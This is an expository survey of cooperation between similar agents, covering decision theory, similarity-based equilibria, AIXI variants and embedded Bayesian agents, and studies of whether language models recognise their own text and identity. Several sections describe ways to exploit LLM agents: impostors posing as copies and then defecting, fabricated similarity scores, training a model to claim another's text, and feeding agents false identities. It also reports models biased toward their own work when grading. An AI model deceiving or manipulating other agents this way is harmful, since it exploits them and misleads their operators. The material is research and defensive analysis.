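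In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that sharp boundaries are normal in decision theory. Any agent that maximises expected value changes its choice when one option goes from slightly worse to slightly better than another. Demski also argued that causal decision theory similarly leaves something unexplained, since it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than to learn that the two run on separate computers. Demski suggested treating suppositions about algorithms as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities, but granted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

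A more direct reply is that a player only needs to know how the two programs' moves are related, not whether the programs are the same. Anyone who knows how both calculators work can read one display and work out the other, whether or not they count the algorithms as the same. In a game, the payoffs also determine what an output means, because cooperating is whichever move gives the other player 3 points. Suppose a twin's wiring is reversed, so that it always makes the opposite move to the player's. Cooperating then earns the player 0 and defecting earns 4, so the player should defect, even if both machines run the same algorithm.

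This reply is enough for EDT, because an EDT agent considers only how likely the other agent is to cooperate given that it cooperates itself. The reply helps FDT less, because an FDT agent ignores some correlations, such as the one between paying the predictor and having no termites, and so still has to determine which correlations come from a shared computation.

### Likeness by degrees

Dependence can be partial. In one of MacAskill's examples, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor does nothing that resembles running the player's algorithm. Demski answered that there could still be a weak dependence. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. A Scottish player who read it could suppose that if they chose differently, everyone else in that 10% would too, although a shift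 of 10% might not change the prediction.

Language models also seem to respond to dependence more than to identity. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

Kundu and colleagues express partial similarity as a number b, the probability that if one player changed its strategy, the other would make the same change rather than keep its current strategy. A strategy that both players use is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if neither expects to gain by changing it. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, while at b = 1 the players must use whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff.

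With the payoffs used so far, the break-even point is one third, the same as for a player who isn't sure whether the other is a copy. If b is higher, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind.

Some games have no such equilibrium for certain values of b. In one, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller takes some of the other's business. Kundu and colleagues proved that no shared strategy is stable in this game if b is between 0.4 and 0.5.

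### Cooperation from one noisy number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied players who learn only a single number about each other. As in a program game, each player submits a policy. But a policy doesn't receive the other's code. It receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and the simplest policies cooperate if this number is no higher than a threshold θ:

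```
Player i observes:             |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ
Player i cooperates if this number is at most θᵢ
```

Each player's noise Zᵢ is a separate random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each player observes 1/4 plus noise. The first player cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

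If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. The table shows what happens if the first player lowers its threshold while the second keeps its own at 1.

| First player's threshold | First cooperates | Second cooperates | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

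Lowering the threshold makes the first player stricter and also makes the two policies less alike, so the first player's cooperation falls twice as fast as the second player's. But the first player loses three times as much from each percentage point drop in the second player's cooperation as it gains from each percentage point drop in its own, so it ends up worse off. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it only makes the second player less cooperative. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the people who submit the policies.

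With uniformly distributed noise, cooperation is stable if cooperating gives the other player at least twice as much as defecting gives oneself. The players' thresholds must be equal, but they can be lower than 1, in which case the players cooperate only some of the time. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The amount of noise doesn't matter in this model, since players can scale their thresholds with it. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because players would have to cooperate however different the other seemed.

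Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem supports the same outcomes, including unequal ones. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, natural restrictions on the measure rule out unequal outcomes in the best equilibria. The main restrictions are that the measure treats both players alike and that no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it. A player getting the worse deal could then do better by copying the other's policy.

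### Training networks to use the signal

Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder prisoner's dilemma to test whether machine learning can find these equilibria. Each policy was a neural network that received the difference signal and ten other numbers and returned three numbers. The closer its outputs were to those of a fixed "cooperate" function, the more it cooperated. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. Training alternated between the networks, improving each against the other's current policy.

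In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing by using the signal unless the other already does, because defecting is always best against an opponent that ignores it. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. After this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

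The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The method had also given them the policy's basic form in advance. The experiment therefore shows that partial cooperation can survive selfish training, but not that selfish training would produce it without the preparation.

### Similarity scores for language models

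Kundu and colleagues also gave their nine language models similarity scores below 100%. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 2 instead of 3, and the payoff for a lone defector was 3 instead of 4, which puts the break-even point at 50%. The six models that always cooperated at 100% defected at 0% and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, where it did so in 70% of its answers, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. In some answers it reasoned that an identical player would also see that defection was dominant.

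When the researchers increased the benefits of cooperation, so that the break-even point fell to 20% or 10%, three of the five models they retested cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. This suggests that those models were weighing the score against the payoffs. But when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma 4 cooperated only if the difference was 0%. Most models also cooperated less in a game with two other players. If each of those players has a 50% chance of following the model's choice, both do so only 25% of the time.

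Kundu and colleagues then computed real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. Payoffs averaged 1.73 when the scores came from moral dilemmas, close to the 2 for full cooperation. The average was only 1.02 with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations on that exam and judged the similarity itself, the models rated each other as much more alike than their answers were, and the average rose to 1.62.

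### Impostors

An agent that cooperates with apparent copies can be exploited by a program that looks like a copy but defects. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of their model in which a player can sometimes force the other's difference reading to 0. Suppose an impostor that always defects does this with probability q and is otherwise exposed. It earns 4 points when it succeeds and 1 when it is exposed, for an average of 1 + 3q. This is more than the 3 points for honest cooperation if q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, the impostor averages 3.7 points and its victim 0.1.

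Cooperating can still be worthwhile when impostors are common. If a fraction f of apparent copies are impostors, agents that cooperate with all apparent copies average 3(1 − f) points, which is more than the 1 point for mutual defection as long as f is below two thirds. But if true copies and impostors meet at random, the impostors always average 1 point more. If successful programs spread, the impostors will take over unless the copies get better at detecting them.

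Some language models are easy to deceive with a similarity score. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, so it revealed nothing about either player. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate agents with fabricated scores, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

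Even an accurate agreement score can miss a difference between two algorithms. A twin that defects only when the stakes are high might match the original on 999 of 1,000 test questions and score 99.9%. If the one mismatch is the high-stakes question, the score is misleading in the game where it matters most. Agreement on questions with a correct answer is also weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because any competent model can give that answer. Kundu and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies make similar errors, so shared mistakes may not be much stronger evidence.

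A long record of behaviour is harder to fake. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models inferred their similarity from past games with each other or from how each had played against the same third parties. An impostor would have to act like a copy throughout those games, though it could still defect in the last one.

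Identical code is the hardest sign to fake, but someone still has to verify that the code shown is the code that runs. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could tell the agents how similar they are, or that the agents might see that they came from the same code base. They also conjecture that it could be enough to know that similar learning procedures produced both policies. A shared origin is harder to imitate than behaviour, but one of the programs may have changed since then.

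When nobody can inspect the code, a mediator could hide the real game among test games that look exactly like it. If one game in a hundred is real, an impostor that defects in just one of them has a 1% chance of choosing the real one.

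## Agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's

A similarity score comes from outside the agent, and somebody has to supply it. An agent can also judge for itself how closely its choice is tied to another's, if it has a single model that predicts both. Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma and an agent that considers four possible worlds. Each world fixes both players' moves, and the agent gives the worlds these probabilities:

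| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 45% | 5% |
| **The agent defects** | 5% | 45% |

One player's move doesn't affect the other's in any of these worlds. An agent that splits the table into separate beliefs about itself and the other player keeps only each player's total probability for each move, which is 50%. It expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects.

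An agent that keeps the whole table can suppose that it cooperates and cross out the bottom row, or suppose that it defects and cross out the top one. Either way, the other player matches it with 90% probability, so the agent expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, as in the earlier example. The agent's choice is evidence about which world it is in, and therefore about the other player.

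AIXI can't reason like this because it predicts only its percepts (observations and rewards) and takes its own actions as given. Several later designs also predict the agent's actions, but they differ in whether they connect those predictions to anything else.

### Self-AIXI keeps two sets of beliefs

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), wanted an agent that learns how to act instead of searching through every possible future. AIXI repeats its whole search after each percept and throws the earlier work away. Their agent, Self-AIXI, stores that work in a second set of beliefs:

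```
ξ   beliefs about the environment, which it updates on percepts
ζ   beliefs about its own policy, which it updates on its actions

Self-AIXI takes the action a with the highest expected reward,
if it does a now in ξ and then goes on acting as ζ predicts.
```

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead. By its own estimate, the action it chooses is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicted, so it learns from observing its own actions to expect slightly better behaviour from itself. Planning one step ahead with that better forecast is like planning two steps ahead, and each repetition is like adding another step.

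Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, provided that it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that after an unusual action, Self-AIXI's predicted behaviour must not fall much further short of the best possible play than it normally does. They also tested small computable versions of both agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

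They conjectured that the condition holds in all but exotic cases. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for agents that use a simplicity prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never approaches the best policy, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. Cole Wyeth pointed out the same failure in an online post at about the same time, but without a full proof.

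Self-AIXI's own policy must also be among the policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues assumed that it is. In 2025, two groups, including Wyeth's, showed that a reflective oracle can provide a suitable list of policies.

None of this helps against a copy, because no information passes between ξ and ζ. If Self-AIXI becomes certain that it will cooperate, its forecast of the other player does not change. Like the agent that keeps only the totals of the table, it treats the two players' actions as independent, however accurately it models itself.

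### Joint AIXI and the echo

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct way of merging the two sets of beliefs. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had printed both. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and predicts the next percept:

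```
                              weight of programs that print  history, a, e
P( e | history, a )    =     ──────────────────────────────────────────────
                              weight of programs that print  history, a
```

Programs that predicted the agent's action gain weight over those that didn't, so the agent's choice changes its beliefs about the world. Otherwise, joint AIXI plans the same way AIXI does.

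Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. The likely cause was that its list of hypotheses lacked the correct one. Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis on the list, so no program on the list describes the agent and its environment together, even if the environment is trivial.

Wyeth and Hutter's proof uses a trivial environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as a reward. In the clone game, each copy looks much like this environment to the other. The proof shows that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct echo keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1, so it never settles on the right prediction. AIXI, which takes its actions as given, learns the echo whatever the actions are.

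However, Joint AIXI doesn't come to expect the wrong digit. A program may stop printing, so the probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1. Joint AIXI might give 0.7 to the correct digit and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 for the sequence ending there. Normalisation divides each digit's probability by their sum so that they add up to 1, which raises 0.7 to 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the normalised agent learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

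The negative result assumes the worst possible actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that misleads it. The proof therefore removes the guarantee that AIXI had, but doesn't show that a working joint AIXI would fail to recognise an echo. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI a neat solution, because its own behaviour is among its hypotheses and there is no reason to treat its actions as adversarial. They think its most serious limitation is that it still needs unlimited computation.

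### Beliefs over whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues built a general theory on the same idea. They call a joint rule for the agent's actions and its percepts a universe. A universe may contain other agents, including agents that are trying to predict this one. An embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe a prior probability and then repeats three steps:

1. For each available action, it supposes that it takes the action, reweights the universes accordingly, and works out the reward it can expect.
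2. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.
3. It updates its beliefs on the action it took and on the percept that followed.

The agent behaves as if its choice determined which universe it lives in. A causal decision theorist would leave out the reweighting in the first step and learn only from percepts. The reweighting also requires the agent to give every action a nonzero probability, because it can't condition on an action with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty", and a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it.

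Whether such an agent acts differently from AIXI depends on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. They measure the departure from independence in bits:

```
              prior probability of this policy in this environment
S  =  log₂   ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
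              prior probability of the policy × prior probability of the environment
```

In the table of four worlds, each move has a total probability of 0.5, so each world would have a probability of 0.25 if the moves were independent. A world with matching moves has S = log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.85 bits, and one with different moves has S = log₂(0.05/0.25), or −2.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.53 bits. This average is called the mutual information, and it measures how much you can learn about one player's move from seeing the other's. It is 1 bit for exact copies that are equally likely to make either move, and 0 for strangers.

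A twin that usually makes the opposite move also scores 0.53 bits, although the agent should defect against it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures how tightly two policies are linked, whether or not they are alike. This isn't a problem in their theory because the agent decides using the whole table instead of S, and the table shows the direction of the link as well as its strength. Against the opposite twin, the agent expects 0.3 points from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting.

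Linked beliefs can also improve predictions. When an agent has to predict another in a situation new to both, it can base its forecast on what it would do itself. A Bayesian agent's total prediction error can't exceed a limit set by the prior probability of the true universe, and linking the beliefs lowers this limit by S. The limit may be far above the actual error, so a large S doesn't guarantee better forecasts in every universe. But linked beliefs never predict worse, on average over the agent's own prior, than separate beliefs built from the same totals.

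### Why a simplicity prior favours copies

A prior that favours short programs automatically links the agent to others. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents, each with a 1,000-bit program, takes about 2,000 bits. If both agents run the same program, the description takes only 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Under this prior, S is roughly the length of the policy's program plus the length of the environment's program, minus the length of the shortest program for both.

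Meulemans and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's prior always links policies and environments in this way, whichever universal machine defines program length. They also proved that S, which measures the strength of this link in bits, has no upper limit. They conclude that reasoning from likeness follows from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and that a simplicity prior should make identical agents cooperate.

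The last step is weaker than it looks, because the theorem guarantees some link but the link may be too weak to change a decision. A universe with a copy is far more probable than a universe with one particular stranger whose program is 1,000 bits long. But there are a great many such strangers, and others have very short programs, such as one that always defects. Their combined weight doesn't shrink as the agent's own program gets longer. If the statement "the other player runs the same program" takes c bits, the prior probability of a copy is on the order of 2^(−c), which is 1/8 for three bits and about 1/1,000 for ten. The number of bits depends on the universal machine.

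### Two copies that have to find out

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, an agent must assign a probability of at least one third to facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues worked out a case where two copies can reach that probability by playing. They used different payoffs, but the argument also applies here.

Both agents care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other having the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same list. They are identical and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move, but neither knows this at the start.

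A copy is certain to have matched the agent's moves so far. An independent player matches them only with some probability m, the share of the list that would have made those moves. By Bayes's rule, the probability s of facing a copy after any run of matching moves is:

```
s  =  α / ( α + (1 − α)·m )
```

At first m is 1 and s equals α. Suppose that a fifth of the policies on the list, by weight, always defect against a defector, and that in each round half of the others that have defected so far cooperate for the first time. As both agents keep defecting, m falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on towards 0.2, and s rises.

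| Prior probability of a copy | Course of play |
|---|---|
| 5% | Both defect forever, and s never exceeds 21% |
| 10% | Both defect for six rounds, then cooperate forever |
| 20% | Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate forever |
| 40% | Both cooperate from the start |

In the second row, s rises from 33.1% after five rounds to 34.3% after six, passing one third. Further matching moves can only raise it, so the agents don't go back to defecting. With this list, they eventually cooperate if α is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general, α has to exceed M/(2 + M), where M is the value that m approaches.

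Each agent cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate in the same round. The earlier rounds serve only as evidence that the two are alike. The agents are not trying to avoid retaliation, because they ignore all later rounds.

A decoupled agent can play exactly the same way. Meulemans and colleagues replaced the copy hypothesis with one in which the environment repeats the agent's move, and gave it the same prior probability α. The formula for s and the table stay the same. This agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate.

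They argue that simplicity justifies the copy hypothesis, whereas the repeating environment is an arbitrary addition. But the clone game showed that a program that repeats its input is also very short, so simplicity favours both. The copy hypothesis has a clearer advantage when the two copies receive different inputs. The repeating-environment hypothesis then predicts the wrong moves, while an agent that believes the other shares its policy can consider what that policy would do with the other's inputs.

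### Equilibria that depend on untaken actions

Game theorists usually use Nash equilibrium to describe where learners end up, but it leaves out any link between the players' choices. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In one, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the best policy given its beliefs, including beliefs about what its own action reveals, and nothing that happens during play contradicts those beliefs.

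Mutual cooperation in a single round can be such an equilibrium. Both agents are certain that both will cooperate, and they do. Whether cooperating is also the best choice depends on what each thinks would follow if it defected, which never happens:

| If the agent defected, it thinks the other would | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Defect too | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate all the same | 3 | 4 |

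Meulemans and colleagues give these beliefs a meaning by treating certainty as the limit of near-certainty. An agent might assign a 99% probability to both cooperating and 1% to both defecting, then 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on. At every stage, the agent's own defection implies that the other defects. If the small probability instead goes to worlds where only the agent defects, the second row applies and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Cooperative play cannot show which row is correct, however long it continues.

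An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by requiring all agents to use the same probability distribution over allowed universes when they judge actions that nobody takes. The distribution might reflect kinship between animals or a rule that both players come from the same training run. If it allows only matching moves, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If it makes the moves independent, the embedded equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

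An embedded equilibrium differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared device sends each player a private recommendation. A player who ignores its recommendation in a correlated equilibrium still expects the others to follow theirs, whereas a player who deviates in an embedded equilibrium may expect the others to have deviated too.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayesian agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The agents must know their own payoffs, see every move, have a grain of uncertainty and have a grain of truth, which here means giving positive probability to the universe that contains them. If they also share the same beliefs over universes, as copies do, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also an embedded equilibrium, and the copies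 with a prior of 5% converge to it.

It guarantees even less when agents have to learn their payoffs or see different things. Meulemans and colleagues showed that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make it a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent may expect any departure from its policy to be disastrous, like the two Bayesian agents that never left their routines in Matching Pennies. Embedded agents may also expect this because they can treat the departure itself as a sign that they live in a bad universe. Deliberate exploration might free agents from such policies, but Meulemans and colleagues leave that to future work and warn that random exploration can also do an agent permanent harm.

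### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems require agents whose hypotheses include universes containing agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtained such agents by giving the programs that describe universes access to a reflective oracle. They also invented an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that programs can consult about its own forecasts.

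The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs that can query an oracle. Each query has the form "After this history, does the predictor give the next digit a probability greater than p of being 1?" The predictor's forecasts depend on the programs' output, which depends on the oracle's answers, which depend on the forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers exists. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly p.

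Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor gives no weight to programs that run forever without printing anything, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original method. But it requires all agents to have the same prior, and it limits how many questions a program may ask before each output, so an agent can't plan over an endless future. An agent can instead look further ahead and allow less error as time passes. Agents that do this still approach a subjective equilibrium, with some correlation from their separate histories.

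More than one inductor may fit the same prior, and all the agents have to use the same one. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" between the agents, and consider doing without it a challenge. Critics had made the same complaint about shared reflective oracles.

### Whether conditioning is the right comparison

The cooperation in these examples depends on evidential reasoning, so it is subject to the same dispute as the termite letter and other cases where an act is only a symptom. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning. It allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and it matches how present AI models predict, since they estimate what follows a given action and can't easily separate causes from signs. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks such cooperation is a mistake.

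They also have a more principled argument. Causal decision theory, they say, treats an action as an intervention from outside, which is correct if the agent is outside the system it models. But an embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, and nothing intervenes from outside. A causal theorist can accept this description and still insist that a choice should be judged by its effects, as Lewis did for prisoners who are entirely physical.

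Functional decision theory requires supposing that an algorithm gives an output it doesn't give. An embedded Bayesian agent avoids this problem because it doesn't know which policy it is running, so it can suppose that it cooperates or defects without contradicting anything it knows.

But this uncertainty fades as the agent learns to predict its own actions. After a long run of cooperation, it is almost certain that it will cooperate again, and the value it assigns to defecting depends on how it divides the tiny remaining probability. Defecting is worth about 1 point if most of that probability goes to universes where the shared policy switches to defection, but almost 4 if most of it goes to universes where the agent defects by mistake while its copy cooperates. In the second case, the agent has a reason to defect. The hardware fault that stopped evidential agents from cooperating with their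 copies works in the same way. The problem doesn't arise in the example with two copies because every hypothesis there contains only deterministic policies, which never make such mistakes.

The agent may also be wrong about how alike the players are. When the agent with a 10% prior plays a program that always defects, six rounds of mutual defection look the same as they would against a copy, so the agent cooperates in the seventh round and gets 0. The moves no longer match, so the agent rules out an exact copy and defects from then on. The mistake lowers its total score by 1 point.

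In a game played once, nothing corrects the mistake. An agent with a prior above one third cooperates with every opponent it knows nothing about. To do better, it would need outside evidence, which could be forged.

### From ideal agents to language models

Nobody can run these agents, because they and many of the universes they have to consider are incomputable. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version will violate the grain-of-truth condition and only approximate Bayesian updating. They don't know whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear.

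They nevertheless see their agents as idealised versions of foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current language models and agents. Such a network learns to predict the next item in a sequence, whether that is an observation or one of its own actions, so it is a joint model of actions and percepts. It predicts without simulating another agent that is simulating it, so it can't get caught in an endless regress. In their account, reasoning step by step about what the other agent expects adds no information, but it gives an imperfect predictor more computation with which to approach the ideal answer.

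Unlike an embedded Bayesian agent, which updates an explicit prior on one unbroken history, a neural network is trained by gradient descent on large batches of separate episodes. A network fitted to past data may forecast badly once other agents change. It is an open problem whether training can produce something close to Bayesian prediction with a simplicity prior. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, using the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy. Meulemans and colleagues criticise this because the agent then learns from past rewards instead of from predictions of a changing future.

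If vast numbers of agents run on the same few models, knowing that they are similar might let them coordinate with little communication. Experiments from 2026 give this idea mixed support. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues studied language models that inferred their similarity from earlier play, as the two copies above do. But the smaller learners that Weis and colleagues trained defected against each other even when a signal identified them.

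## Whether language models can recognise and predict themselves

Most of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperate when told in the prompt that the other player is identical to them. Otherwise, a model has to find this out for itself. It could notice that the other player writes the way it does, or it could compare names, which works only if it knows which model it is. If the two instances have received different instructions, it also has to predict what it would do with the other's instructions. Researchers have tested all of these abilities outside games.

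### Recognising one's own text

In the simplest test, a model is given a text and answers whether it wrote that text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave this test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It used 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, and each model had written a tenth of them. A model that always answered no would therefore be right 90% of the time, but the models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

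When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of them. In one answer, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the mistaken grounds that it had not been released yet.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between two errors that have different effects in a game. GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never identified a text as their own. A player that does this treats its copies as strangers and misses the gains from cooperating with them. GLM-4.5 claimed to have written nearly half of all texts, but most of the ones it claimed were by other models. If a player mistakes strangers for copies and cooperates with them, it gets 0 points whenever they defect.

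*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting earlier findings on whether models can recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 reliably told its own text from human text, but Davidson and colleagues found in the same year that models mainly claimed as their own whichever answer seemed best to them. St. Amand and colleagues therefore varied the test, using 21 models and four kinds of text, from summaries to computer code. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in all their tests.

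Accuracy depended heavily on who had written the other text. When a model had to pick its own text from two, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which it outranked the other author on a public leaderboard. A model that simply claims the better text looks good at recognising itself when its rivals are weak, and falls below 50% when they are strong. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be against an author of equal rank:

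| | Picking its own text from two | Judging a single text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Average of all ranked models | 60% | 54% |

The last column is closer to a game, because a player usually sees messages from one opponent and has nothing to compare them with. Suppose a player thinks there is a 25% chance that it faces a copy, and then judges a message to be its own. If it is right 54% of the time about both its own text and other text, the chance rises only to 28%, which is below the one third at which cooperating becomes the better choice with the payoffs used so far. With Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy, the chance rises to 35%, which is just enough. Reading more messages helps only if the mistakes are independent, but a model that mistakes a similar style for its own once will probably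 do so again.

Some apparent self-recognition may be a preference for familiar text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research in which models gave higher marks to text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models' apparent preference for their own work disappeared when authorship was hidden and the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and the strictness of each grader. But labels attributing identical work to the grader or to another model still shifted the marks. An agent influenced in this way responds to a claim that another agent is related to it, which an impostor can easily make, rather than to evidence for that claim.

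St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, and accuracy generally rose on kinds of text and question left out of the training. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own, and when it then graded texts, it ranked the Qwen model's more than one place higher on average. A developer could therefore train an agent to recognise its copies, but whoever controls the training could instead make it treat somebody else's agent as a copy.

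### Recognising a copy in conversation

A player that can talk to its opponent before the game can ask questions to try to find out whether the opponent is a copy. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine models interview a partner and decide whether it was the same model. The partner was either a copy or a different model told to imitate the interviewer. The table shows how often three of the models accepted their partner as a copy.

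| Interviewer | Real copy | GPT-5.4 posing as a copy | Gemini 3.1 Pro posing as a copy | Claude Opus 4.6 posing as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | – | 2 of 38 | 1 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 | – | 17 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its copies but also accepted GPT-5.4 every time. If Claude cooperated with every partner it accepted, GPT-5.4 could defect and take 4 points in each game. GPT-5.4 was hard to fool but rejected most of its own copies. If two GPT-5.4 instances interviewed each other and judged independently at this rate, both would accept in only about 3% of meetings.

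Opus relied heavily on style. When the researchers told it to ignore style and identity and judge by how its partner handled problems, it accepted Gemini 3.1 Pro as another Opus in 24 of 25 conversations. Two capable models can solve many of the same problems, so judging by ability mostly helps to detect weaker impostors. Style is also easy to learn. Gemini's imitation became almost undetectable when it could talk to a real Opus beforehand, and anyone with access to a public model can prepare in the same way.

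### Knowing which model one is

A player that can't question its opponent may still learn the opponent's name. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8% of the answers named the exact model. Another 56.4% were correct but incomplete, often giving only the company or model family, and 35.6% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was GPT-5 all ten times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always said it was gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

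If Claude Sonnet 5 believes it is GPT-5, it will mistake its own copy for a different model when it learns that its opponent is Claude Sonnet 5, and it would mistake GPT-5 for a copy. Two instances of Claude Sonnet 5 with this belief will get matching answers if they ask each other's names, because both will say "GPT-5", but a GPT-5 that names itself correctly will give the same answer. An operator can prevent this by putting the right name in the model's instructions.

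Other mistakes about identity also tend to involve famous names. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that accepted a false identity when a questioner gave them one, and they accepted Claude's most easily. An opponent could exploit this by telling an agent that they are both the same model.

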